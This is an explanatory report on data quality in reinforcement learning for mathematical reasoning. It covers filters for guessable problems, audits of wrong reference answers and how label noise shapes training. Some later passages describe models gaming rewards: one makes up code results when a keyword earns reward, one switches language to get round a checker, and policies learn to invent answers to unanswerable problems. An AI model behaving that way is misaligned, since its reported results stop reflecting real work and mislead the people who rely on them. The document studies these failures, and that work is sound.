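| Direct answers that match | Chance of removal in the Kimi test | Yue and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Keep |
| 1% | 8% | Remove |
| 4% | 28% | Remove |
| 33% | 96% | Keep |
| 90% | Practically 100% | Keep |

The two rules differ most on a problem with three possible answers, which a blind guesser gets right 33% of the time. The Kimi test almost always removes it, while the other rule keeps it as an easy problem. This hardly matters on the AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers, so a model that gives the right one a third of the time has probably solved the problem or remembered it. But on a training set full of remainders and yes/no questions, the other rule would keep the most guessable problems.

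Yue and colleagues' rule makes sense for choosing evaluation problems, because they counted a problem as solved if any of up to 1,024 attempts matched the reference answer. With that many attempts, even a very low guess rate often produces a false success, so they needed to exclude problems that guessing solves even rarely. In training with 16 rollouts per problem, few groups of rollouts contain a rare match, but a guess rate of 33% produces about five lucky answers per group. A training filter therefore gains more from removing problems whose answers are guessed frequently.

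Their rule removes a problem after a single match, so its strictness depends on the number of samples. They partly acknowledge this by calling the rule heuristic. A model guessing uniformly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would match a given answer at least once in 100 attempts about 10% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. With enough attempts, the rule would remove every problem that the model couldn't already answer often. They say only that they sampled multiple times, so it is unclear how much of the reduction from 30 problems to 18 reflects the problems themselves.

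### Counting possible answers

A developer can also estimate how many answers a problem allows without sampling answers. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) does this for reasoning questions derived from programming tasks. It uses the test case outputs to determine how many potential answers each question has, and removes questions with eight or fewer. It also has a large Qwen model vote on whether each question is easy to guess, and removes those that the majority of votes mark as easy.

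This works because a programming task has many inputs, so a program can count the different outputs. A mathematics problem usually has one answer, so a person or a model has to infer the range of possible answers from the wording. Counting also ignores how often each answer occurs, so a task with 50 different outputs would pass even if the correct output is −1, meaning "impossible", in most of its test cases.

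The most detailed rules for mathematics are in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The team started with over a million mathematics and science questions. They argue that guessable questions teach a model to guess within its chain of thought, and that a model which has learned this stops benefiting from longer reasoning. They therefore removed:

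- yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and questions whose wording supplies a short list of candidates
- questions that allow only a few answers by their nature, such as the rank of a matrix
- questions whose reference answer is unusually frequent across the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π
- questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula, or that give their own answer away

The second of these rules addresses the hidden multiple-choice questions that the judge in *Big-Math* tended to miss. "What is the rank of this 3 × 3 matrix?" lists no options, but only 0, 1, 2 and 3 are possible. Unlike the Kimi test, the rule doesn't depend on a model guessing the right answer. The last rule would apply to the triangle problem whose statement included the bound of 8r².

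The frequency rule looks less efficient. Removing every problem with one of the ten most common answers would shrink MATH by a fifth, yet a policy that always gave the most common answer would rarely be right. Guesses become a problem when a policy fits them to the question, for instance by answering 0 whenever a problem asks for the limit of a complicated expression. A rule based on both the answer and the type of question could remove problems open to such guesses and keep those like "Find the number of integer solutions", where an answer of 0 may require a real proof. The team doesn't say what counts as unusually frequent, so its rule may remove a much smaller share of problems than in the MATH example.

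Reflection also tried to avoid shortcuts when generating new problems. For university-level mathematics, a model had to solve each question it wrote and revise any that it could solve in one or two lines. For harder questions, independent solvers looked for unintended shortcuts. Because these checks allow a chain of thought, they could catch problems whose answers can be reached through incomplete reasoning, which a test of direct guessing misses. This depends on the solvers looking for shortcuts as inventive as those a policy finds by accident during training.

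### Format and effort as indirect protection

Other recipes use broader rules. *Magistral* (2025), on the reasoning model from the French company Mistral, limits mathematics problems to those with numerical answers or expressions, and converts multiple-choice questions to statements, partly to make them harder. An expression such as x² + 3x − 7 is much harder to guess than a small integer. *DAPO* made the opposite choice and gave up such answers so that its checker would make fewer mistakes.

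*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), from Nvidia, removes multiple-choice and true/false questions. It also drops questions that DeepSeek-R1 answers in fewer than 2,000 tokens and keeps only some of those that take 2,000 to 4,000, which leaves about 49,000 problems. A weaker model may well be able to guess the answer to a question that a strong model solves quickly. But an answer can be easy to guess even when the solution is long. DeepSeek-R1 could use thousands of tokens looking for the right moves in the clay problem, where the answer is 2.

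*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* removes questions without a checkable answer by dropping any that contain words such as "Explain" or "How". Taken literally, this rule also drops every question that begins "How many", including many whose answers are small whole numbers. This may unintentionally reduce guessing, but it would also remove counting problems, which include some of the hardest in competition mathematics.

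### The missing comparison

Neither *Kimi k1.5* nor *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* reports training the same model with and without the guessing test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't report such a comparison for its rules either. *DAPO* breaks down its improvement on AIME 2024, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with the full method, into five steps, but each step changes the training algorithm, so the contribution of the integer answers is unknown.

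A guessing test removes easy problems along with guessable ones, so the filtered dataset is both smaller and harder, and either change could affect accuracy. Comparing accuracy before and after filtering therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of removing guessable problems. A control run would need to discard the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, chosen without regard to guessing. Even then, final-answer accuracy on a test like the AIME might not reflect the benefit, because its answers are integers and a policy that has learned to guess integers well can do so there too.

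## How do wrong and ambiguous reference answers get into datasets, and how common are they?

A guessing test compares a model's guesses with the stored answer, so it works only if that answer is right. Zhu and Kang re-checked labels that earlier researchers had meant to be wrong. Those researchers had taken problems from the training set DeepScaleR and collected answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the references. Zhu and Kang picked 20 of these labels at random and found that eight were correct.

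They name two causes: the checker sometimes failed to recognize that two answers were equal, and DeepScaleR stored only one answer for some problems that had several. To clean the whole set, they had GPT-5 Pro look for every correct answer to each problem, ran a rule-based checker against the longer list, and had GPT-5 judge what was left. GPT-5 Pro identified incomplete references for 9.0% of the items. They excluded 16.4% of the items because of these and the checker's misses, which left 12,769 problems. If the true share of correct labels were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the pipeline missed some, though a final hand check of 100 items found no mistakes by the judge.

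None of these figures is the overall wrong-label rate for DeepScaleR. The 40% and the 16.4% measure how often Qwen's answers were right when they were presumed false. The 9.0% is the share of DeepScaleR references that were incomplete among problems where Qwen and the reference disagreed, and problems with several valid answers are more likely to cause disagreements. If Qwen and the reference disagreed on 40% of DeepScaleR's problems and every other reference was complete, 3.6% of all references would be incomplete. The 9.0% also excludes references that are simply wrong.

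### Four kinds of bad reference

In one problem from SVAMP, a set of grade-school word problems, someone has 14 bags holding 28 cookies in total, and the question is how many bags there are. The stored answer is 2, the number of cookies per bag, rather than 14. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found this error while cleaning 15 older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

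An incomplete list is also a wrong label if the problem asks for all the answers. One problem in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. There are infinitely many such pairs.

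**Some problems have several valid answers, but the dataset stores only one.** In the earlier example, "Find an integer x with x² − 5x + 6 = 0" was stored with only one of its two roots. Unlike with a wrong label, a valid rollout can still match if it finds the stored root.

Another Omni-MATH problem is under-specified. It asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3 but includes no figure. The reference answer is 23. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the automatic judge marked this reply incorrect.

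In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The task is to find how many cows are then in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty, so a rollout can match the reference answer only by guessing which part of the problem is the misprint.

### From the source to the training file

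The source's own answer key can be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of statistical reasoning, took multiple-choice questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly and compared them with the original exam materials. Two of the 25 answer keys in a high-school exam were wrong. One had swapped simple random sampling and stratified sampling.

Forum posts don't have an official answer key. NuminaMath, a collection of roughly 860,000 problems and the main source of *Big-Math*, includes problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum. According to Albalak and colleagues, its compilers kept posts with a lot of mathematical typesetting and at least one boxed answer or end-of-proof symbol. These features suggest that a post contains a finished solution, but they are weak evidence that the solution is correct.

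Copying a problem into a dataset can remove something the solver needs. Albalak and colleagues removed 625 problems, or 13%, from a set of American competition problems because they contained drawing code. Searching for drawing code misses problems whose figures are completely gone, and Ballon and colleagues found that most of the 61 Omni-MATH problems with a figure in the original competition had no drawing code left. Copying can also separate a problem from an earlier one it depends on. Some exercises in *UGMathBench* (2025), which draws on a university homework system, use variables defined in an earlier exercise.

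Cleaning can also remove a condition from a problem. Omni-MATH has 54 problems that ask for an estimate, which the competition scored by how close it was to the exact answer. GPT-5 gave one estimate worth 18.44 of 20 points under the stated scoring rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact answer. Albalak and colleagues deleted scoring text from Omni-MATH problems, including the phrase "If the correct answer is X and your answer is Y". If any of those problems stayed in the dataset, the policy would have no indication that an estimate had once been enough.

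The next step is to extract the final answer. NuminaMath doesn't store answers separately, so Albalak and colleagues searched each solution for a boxed expression and kept the problem only if there was exactly one. This gives the wrong label when the box contains an intermediate result. For example, if a solution boxes a circle's radius, 5, and then gives the requested area as 25π in plain text, the label becomes 5. A small typographical error can also make the label wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, describes a problem from another olympiad set whose solution correctly ends in ½√x. The stored final answer is "½, √x", with a comma that turns one expression into two.

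Multi-part questions are a common source of faulty reference answers. A problem might ask for (a) the sum and (b) the product of the roots of x² − 7x + 10 = 0. If the dataset stores only 10 as the reference answer, a rollout that ends with "7 and 10" may get no reward, and one that boxes only the 7 will get none. Albalak and colleagues flagged and removed 87,984 multi-part problems, about 19% of their pool at that point. A developer who uses the same sources without such a filter would have these problems in their dataset.

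Models generate some of the labels. About a third of *Big-Math* comes from Orca-Math, a synthetic collection of grade-school problems. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recomputed NuminaMath's answers because the originals were not guaranteed to be correct. A Qwen model wrote new solutions, a second model scored them, and the answer from a solution with a high enough score became the label. The paper reports about 75% accuracy at a score threshold of 1.0. If that is the share of correct labels, about one in four of the new labels would be wrong.

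Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) catalogued errors in synthetic mathematics data and attributed 52% of the answer errors to faulty logic, such as an unsuitable method or a missed case. Another model could easily make the same mistake, so a policy is probably more likely to produce an answer that matches this kind of wrong label than one caused by a misplaced comma.

When a model writes the question as well as the answer, the question itself may be flawed. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models write 10,000 questions based on NuminaMath problems. They initially estimated that fewer than 30% were flawed. They then selected for flawed questions and had experts annotate the result, so the 39.5% rate in their final benchmark doesn't measure how often the models write flawed questions. Contradictions were the most common flaw, accounting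 for 300 of the 848 flawed questions.

The last step is a rewrite, which can preserve, hide or add an error. Examples are the integer conversion in *DAPO* and the multiple-choice question with two roots in *Big-Math*.

### What the audits found

Most counts of wrong reference answers come from test sets, where a wrong label distorts published scores. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the reference answers for 1,000 GSM8K problems with answers from o3 and examined the disagreements. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on 14 mathematics benchmarks. For training data, *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) inspected by hand open-rs, a set of problems for training reasoning models.

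| Audit | Problems | Used for | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | About 15,300 from DeepScaleR that a Qwen model had "failed" | Training | GPT-5 Pro looked for further valid answers | 9.0% incomplete references |
| Ielanskyi and colleagues | open-rs | Training | Manual inspection | Error rate of "15", presumably per cent |
| Shen and colleagues | 10,000 that models wrote from NuminaMath | Stand-in for synthetic training data | Preliminary estimate | Under 30% flawed questions |
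| Ballon and colleagues | All 4,428 in Omni-MATH | Testing, and a source for *Big-Math* | A mathematician read each problem twice | 5.6% unsuitable for exact-answer checking; references not audited |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 300 from GSM8K | Testing | Manual review if any of several models failed | 8.7% bad questions, 0.3% wrong labels |
| *KisMATH* | 1,000 from GSM8K | Testing | Review of disagreements with o3 | 0.9% ambiguous, 1.1% wrong labels |
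| *UGMathBench* | 300 versions of 100 problems that o1-mini had at least partly failed | Testing | Error analysis | 6.3% bad in the sample, 2.7% estimated overall |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,060 from 14 benchmarks | Testing | Auditing agent | 13.2% with major issues, 8.1% with only minor ones |

The training rows are the weakest part of the table because none gives the share of wrong labels in a random sample from a major training set. There doesn't seem to be a published hand audit of this kind for NuminaMath, DeepScaleR, DAPO-Math-17K or *Big-Math*. For *Big-Math*, Albalak and colleagues considered it infeasible to check every problem and answer by hand, and for most sources they relied on whether a Llama model ever matched the reference answer. They exempted four sources that came with ready-made answers, which supply 17,985 of the final problems. The answers in one of these sources, Omni-MATH,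 are sometimes wrong.

Ballon and colleagues found wrong reference answers by accident. They had two automatic judges grade GPT-5's answers to the 4,181 problems that passed their cleaning, and experts examined 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed. The reference answer was wrong or incomplete in 11 of those 100 cases, and the problem was ill-posed in three. If the sample is typical, the 338 cases include about 37 wrong or incomplete reference answers, or 0.9% of the cleaned set. That is a minimum, because the experts didn't examine cases where the judges agreed.

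### Why the rates differ

Vendrow and colleagues found bad questions almost ten times as often as *KisMATH* did, though both audited the GSM8K test set. Chance could easily explain the difference in wrong labels (1 in 300 against 11 in 1,000), but not the difference in bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question if any one of several models got it wrong, and removed it if they thought it poorly written. *KisMATH* used one strong model, o3, so an ambiguous question never came up for review if o3 read it the way its author had. Vendrow and colleagues also report inconsistent rates. Their introduction says that 5% of GSM8K has errors, but their count for the sample comes to 9%.

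Reported error rates depend as much on what counts as an error as on who does the audit. Ballon and colleagues edited 14.6% of Omni-MATH, but many edits only repaired typesetting or removed clutter. The 5.6% in the table is closer to an error rate, though it includes 115 proof problems with references such as "Yes, proven", which are useless to a checker but not false.

Wang and colleagues' 13.2% figure depends on a model's judgment. They compared the findings of an earlier version of the agent with problems people had documented in three coding and science benchmarks, and between 41% and 58% of the findings matched strictly. The documented lists may be incomplete, so the agent's true precision may be higher. In mathematics, 65% of the major issues were in the problem statement, and more than a quarter were in the evaluation, a category that includes both wrong reference answers and overly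 narrow checking.

Vendrow and colleagues found the same imbalance, but larger. Across their six mathematics sets, 76 of 1,312 questions were bad, and only seven had a wrong label that they could simply correct. A developer who recomputes answers without rereading the questions would therefore miss most of the flaws in sets like these.

Error rates also vary by source, and harder problems don't always have more errors. In SVAMP, 10% of the questions were bad or mislabeled, compared with 0.7% in a set of high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. The MMLU questions are multiple choice, and their options may resolve ambiguities that would remain in an open question.

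### Why errors gather among problems that models fail

A model that solves a problem properly will miss a wrong label, so its failures contain more wrong labels than the dataset as a whole. If *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on correctly labeled problems and *r* the chance that it matches a wrong label, then

$$P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{w(1-r)}{w(1-r) + (1-w)(1-a)}$$

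With *w* = 2% and *r* = 5%, wrong labels account for about 5% of a model's mismatches if it is 60% accurate, 16% if it is 90% accurate, and 66% if it is 99% accurate. This agrees with Vendrow and colleagues' finding that, on their older, easier benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures in most cases.

The best measurements come from coding, where the equivalent of a wrong label is a test that rejects correct programs. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a model-based audit found this flaw in 74% of the tasks that a model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Based on human labels, the rates were 61% and 21%. The flaws caused at least some of the failures, rather than just being more common in difficult tasks. When the researchers repaired some of the flawed tasks by stating the missing requirement, the model passed 2.1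 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

Wrong labels can also make easy problems look hard. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that nearly all the "Hard" problems in open-rs that looked trivial and had no worked solution were mislabeled. A difficulty rating based on how often models match the reference answer would produce this pattern, because even a simple sum has a pass rate near zero when its label is wrong.

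When a model's answer doesn't match the label, a developer can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the question is hard or the label is wrong. Liu, Nathani and colleagues' *WildSci* (2026), a set of science questions with model-written labels, has a category for questions on which most model answers disagree with the label. The researchers note that either explanation is possible for these questions.

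A model's agreement with the reference answer doesn't guarantee that a problem is sound either. An audit based on disagreement misses any error that the auditing model repeats, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 competition. It can't be solved without the question sheets, but GPT-5 gave the reference answer and the judge marked it correct.

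## What does a model learn from a wrong reference answer?

An image classifier trained on a cat photo labeled "dog" shifts toward "dog" even if it would never have given that answer. In RLVR, the policy never sees the label and only receives rewards for its own rollouts, so a wrong label can reinforce a mistake only if some rollout ends in that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *inactive* if the policy has no chance of producing it, and *active* if it has some chance. In the hexagon example, 7,341 was inactive and 540 was active.

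### One group under three labels

Suppose the policy writes 16 rollouts for the hexagon problem. Ten correctly answer 720, two multiply 180 by n − 3 and answer 540, and four make other mistakes. Their advantages depend on the stored label:

| Rollouts | Label 720 (correct) | Label 7,341 (unreachable) | Label 540 (reachable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that answer 720 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Two that answer 540 | −1.29 | 0 | +2.65 |
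| Four with other mistakes | −1.29 | 0 | −0.38 |

The unreachable label only wastes the 16 rollouts and whatever a correct label would have taught.

With 540 as the label, training makes the ten valid solutions less likely, and gives them the same advantage as the four unrelated mistakes.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of damage as the distance between the advantages under the correct label and those under the wrong one. For the hexagon group, the distance is 4.0 with the unreachable label and 6.9 with the reachable one. The maximum for 16 rollouts is 8, which occurs when every advantage changes sign. Training collapsed when the team used the policy's own most common answer as the label for each problem, but it stayed stable when they left out the problems whose labels were wrong. When the policy's most common answer is wrong, it is the easiest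 wrong label for the policy to reach, so most wrong reference answers stored in a dataset should do less harm.

Yang and colleagues' definition, taken literally, makes nearly every wrong label active, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. In their experiments, the inactive labels were strings the policy was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers from its current rollouts. It makes more sense to treat reachability as a probability that changes during training. If the policy answers 540 in 12.5% of its rollouts, 88% of groups of 16 contain a match. If learning from other polygon problems lowers that rate to 1%, only 15% of groups do, although a lone match then gets an advantage of +3.87.

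Most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces only wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used majority answers as labels. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong rollouts rarely matched the wrong labels, so most of them correctly got zero. But suppose the policy never solves a problem and two of its 16 rollouts match a wrong label. Then 14 of the 16 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two wrong rollouts that matched the label.

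### Errors that change and errors that stay

Random errors do little harm if they change each time the model visits a problem. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of rollouts, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, or 80% of it when *p* is 0.1. Ignoring clipping, the expected update still points in the right direction as long as *p* is below one half.

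This argument doesn't apply to a stored label, because a hexagon problem labeled 540 has the same label every time the model trains on it. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent errors.

A label can also be random but fixed, such as an arbitrary integer. The policy can memorize the label if one of its answers ever matches it, but no method of solving problems would predict such labels in general. A few random labels among many correct ones should mostly waste rollouts.

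Zhu and Kang's run with random integers showed that a dataset of only random labels is more harmful. The model may have learned to write plausible integers regardless of the question, but Zhu and Kang did not test this.

Zhu and Kang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels taken from its own wrong answers. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, its choice of tokens became less varied, and its responses became shorter. They call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy earns reward for mistakes it already tends to make and has little incentive to explore alternatives. The difference in reward may partly reflect the choice of problems, since Qwen had already given the wrong answer used as the label for each one.

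### When does a mistake become a rule?

A policy can learn to answer 540 by memorizing the answer to this one problem or by adopting the n − 3 rule. Memorizing the answer may do little harm on other problems, but the rule gives the wrong answer for every polygon. Whether the policy applies the rule more widely depends on the labels of the other polygon problems.

Suppose that two of 16 rollouts on each polygon problem use the rule. They gain on problems whose labels contain the same mistake and lose on problems with correct labels. If every problem affects the rule equally, the share of wrong labels at which gains and losses balance depends on how often the policy is right:

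| Valid rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of the rule, correct label | Advantage of the rule, wrong label | Break-even share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 12.5% |
| 10 | −1.29 | +2.65 | 33% |
| 14 | −2.65 | +2.65 | 50% |

The policy learns the mistake most easily in topics it rarely solves, because applying the mistaken rule there gives up little reward on the correctly labeled problems. A dataset with only 1% wrong labels overall could pass the break-even point in one narrow topic if most of that topic's labels came from a source that repeated the same mistake.

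Some evidence suggests that models memorize wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In mathematics, a Llama model's training reward rose at about the same pace whether none or 90% of the labels were wrong. With only eight training problems, all correctly labeled, a three-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum reward in 55 steps. A smaller Qwen model specialized in mathematics took 302 steps and improved more on test problems. The Qwen models also tolerated many wrong labels in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues found that the best predictor of the difference between the Llama and Qwen models was how well a model's reasoning supported its answers before training.

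Reward errors that recur consistently don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with weak tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there may have been no common trick to learn. Correct programs could also earn reward, whereas correct solutions to a mathematics problem earn none when the reference answer is wrong.

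A policy can learn to repeat a labeler's mistake if the mistake recurs in many labels and the policy sometimes makes it too. But it may not learn the labeler's faulty reasoning. If a label gives the sum of a hexagon's interior angles as 540 degrees instead of 720, the labeler may have misremembered the formula, while the policy may have mistaken the hexagon for a pentagon. Both errors earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever faulty argument the policy already uses.

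Wrong labels written by a language model are more likely to have this effect than typing errors, especially if the model is related to the policy. The risk is greatest when the policy supplies its own labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used the policy's majority answers as labels, the share of correct labels fell steadily before performance collapsed, because each reinforced mistake could become the label for the next update. A stored label can also reinforce a mistake, but it does not change to match the policy's new mistakes.

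### Learning a dataset's conventions

Suppose the ambiguous problem x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has 2 as its stored answer, and that of 16 rollouts, eight answer 2, four answer 3 and four are wrong. The rollouts that answer 2 get +1 and the other eight get −1. The policy learns to give the smaller root, and training penalizes the four valid solutions that end in 3 as heavily as the mistakes.

Learning a reference answer that reflects only a choice of convention is harmless if the dataset makes that choice consistently. "How many natural numbers are less than 5?" has the answer 4 or 5, depending on whether zero counts as a natural number. A policy trained on the answer 4 learns to leave zero out, which helps on tests that do the same. If half the training problems include zero and half exclude it, the updates conflict. The policy can then earn full reward only by memorizing answers or by using clues in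 the wording to guess which convention applies.

Training can also penalize the better response to a flawed problem. The Omni-MATH problem about "the figure shown" has no figure, but its stored answer is 23. If 15 rollouts point out that the figure is missing and one guesses 23, the guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. Enough such problems could teach a policy to invent an answer when it should say that the question can't be answered.

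### Does noise slow learning or reverse it?

Rad and colleagues use their model of competing solutions to derive an equation for the probability *p* that the policy chooses a wrong one on a given problem. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* is the probability that a correct solution earns reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction of change. Wrong solutions disappear when *J* is positive, become dominant when it is negative, and show no systematic trend when it is zero. With a *J* of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards but should reach the same endpoint.

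Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipping the reward of each rollout independently. Accuracy started at about 12.8%, then rose when *J* was positive, barely changed when *J* was zero and fell to nearly 0% when *J* was −0.1. The claim about a common endpoint is less certain, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. They also show that noise changes the endpoint if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

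For the hexagon problem labeled 540, no correct solution earns reward, but two of the six wrong ones do, so *J* is about −0.33. *J* moves toward −1 as 540 becomes more common among the wrong answers. With the unreachable label, *J* is zero. For the quadratic problem, eight of the 12 valid solutions earn reward and no wrong one does, so *J* is about 0.67. When applied to one problem at a time, the theory therefore predicts that a reachable wrong label reverses learning.

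An average over the dataset hides this reversal. Suppose 1,000 problems all have rollouts like the hexagon's, and 100 of them have a reachable wrong label. Overall, correct solutions earn reward 90% of the time and wrong ones about 3% of the time, so *J* is about 0.87. The equation predicts normal learning on 900 problems and a reversal on the other 100, but someone who saw only the average would expect slightly slower learning on all 1,000.

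Wrong labels break two other assumptions. The model gives every wrong solution to a problem the same chance of reward, and the experiments draw each error independently. But a wrong label rewards one particular mistake every time and rejects every correct solution. Ordinary checker errors are not independent either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, although some of this may come from how hard each problem is.

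The equation also treats each problem separately, whereas a policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Yang and colleagues include this in a theorem about early training. If the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, it keeps gaining on that label as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

Here *γ* measures the degree to which learning a correct answer on one problem helps on a mislabeled one, and *G_c* and *G_n* are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems. If *G_c* and *G_n* are equal and *γ* is 0.5, the limit is one third.

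In their experiments with half the labels wrong, the policy's most common answer at first became more accurate on both correctly labeled and mislabeled problems, but accuracy on the mislabeled ones later fell behind. They use the early improvement to correct labels during training. However, the formula has only one term for all the wrong labels, so it treats a hundred unrelated errors the same as a hundred uses of the n − 3 rule.

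### When the error follows a pattern

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on the problem and the output. By this definition, wrong reference answers cause systematic errors.

In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any output that contained a chosen word, even if its answer was wrong. With the word "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's results, and accuracy collapsed. With "Certainly", it mostly put the word before a sound calculation, and accuracy leveled off below that of normal training. They explain the difference by the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs with the rewarded pattern would get from a perfect checker. Common patterns with a negative value led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear.

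On a mislabeled problem that the policy sometimes solves, the conditional advantage of matching the label is always negative (−1.29 for the hexagon). By analogy, a common misconception should be more harmful than a rare one. In another of their experiments, accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it rewarded fewer wrong answers. Labels that are consistently too low might therefore do more harm than a larger number of errors in both directions.

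The analogy has limits. Their models never saw the same problem twice, so they couldn't memorize a wrong answer. The models could also get around wrongful rejections, as Qwen did by learning to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English. Switching languages doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, because an answer of 720 won't match a reference of 540 in any language.

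Gupta and Joshi classify labels copied from a model's own mistakes as errors the policy cannot exploit, and report that these labels reduce accuracy gradually instead of causing collapse. The classification is slightly misleading, since the policy does earn reward by repeating each mistake. But no single behavior earns reward on every problem, the way writing "python" did. Wrong labels that all followed one rule would come closer to rewarding such a behavior. Gupta and Joshi note that no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory exists for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

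## How many wrong reference answers can training tolerate?

Three studies in 2025 found that Qwen models improved nearly as much when trained with corrupted labels or rewards as with correct ones. In 2026, Zhu and Kang reported large losses in performance from wrong labels and called the earlier conclusions invalid. The studies differed in the kinds of corruption they used and in their starting scores, so their results conflict less than their conclusions.

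### Random rewards and incorrect labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on DeepScaleR problems with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Reward | What a rollout had to do | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Match the reference answer | 29.1 |
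| Majority labels | Match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Match that answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Win a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Put something in an answer box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, correct labels added 15.3 points, while incorrect labels and random rewards each added 10.2. Correct labels had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

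The results also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from incorrect labels too, but OLMo2 and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with incorrect labels or random rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it could not run the code. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with incorrect labels or random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, to 64.4%. The same opening lowered a Llama 3.1 model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

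The use of code doesn't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but incorrect labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500. They suggest that many of the incorrect labels were close to the right answer, so mostly sound reasoning earned the reward.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues wrote that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper is often cited as evidence that labels hardly matter, which is a broader claim.

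### Flipped rewards and random labels

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped 40% of the rewards without changing the reference answers. Some correct answers therefore earned nothing, and some wrong ones earned a reward. Accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were accurate.

They also tried rewarding phrases typical of reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at over 70%. This makes the first result weaker evidence of tolerance, because the model could apparently reach a similar score even when its rewards didn't depend on correct answers.

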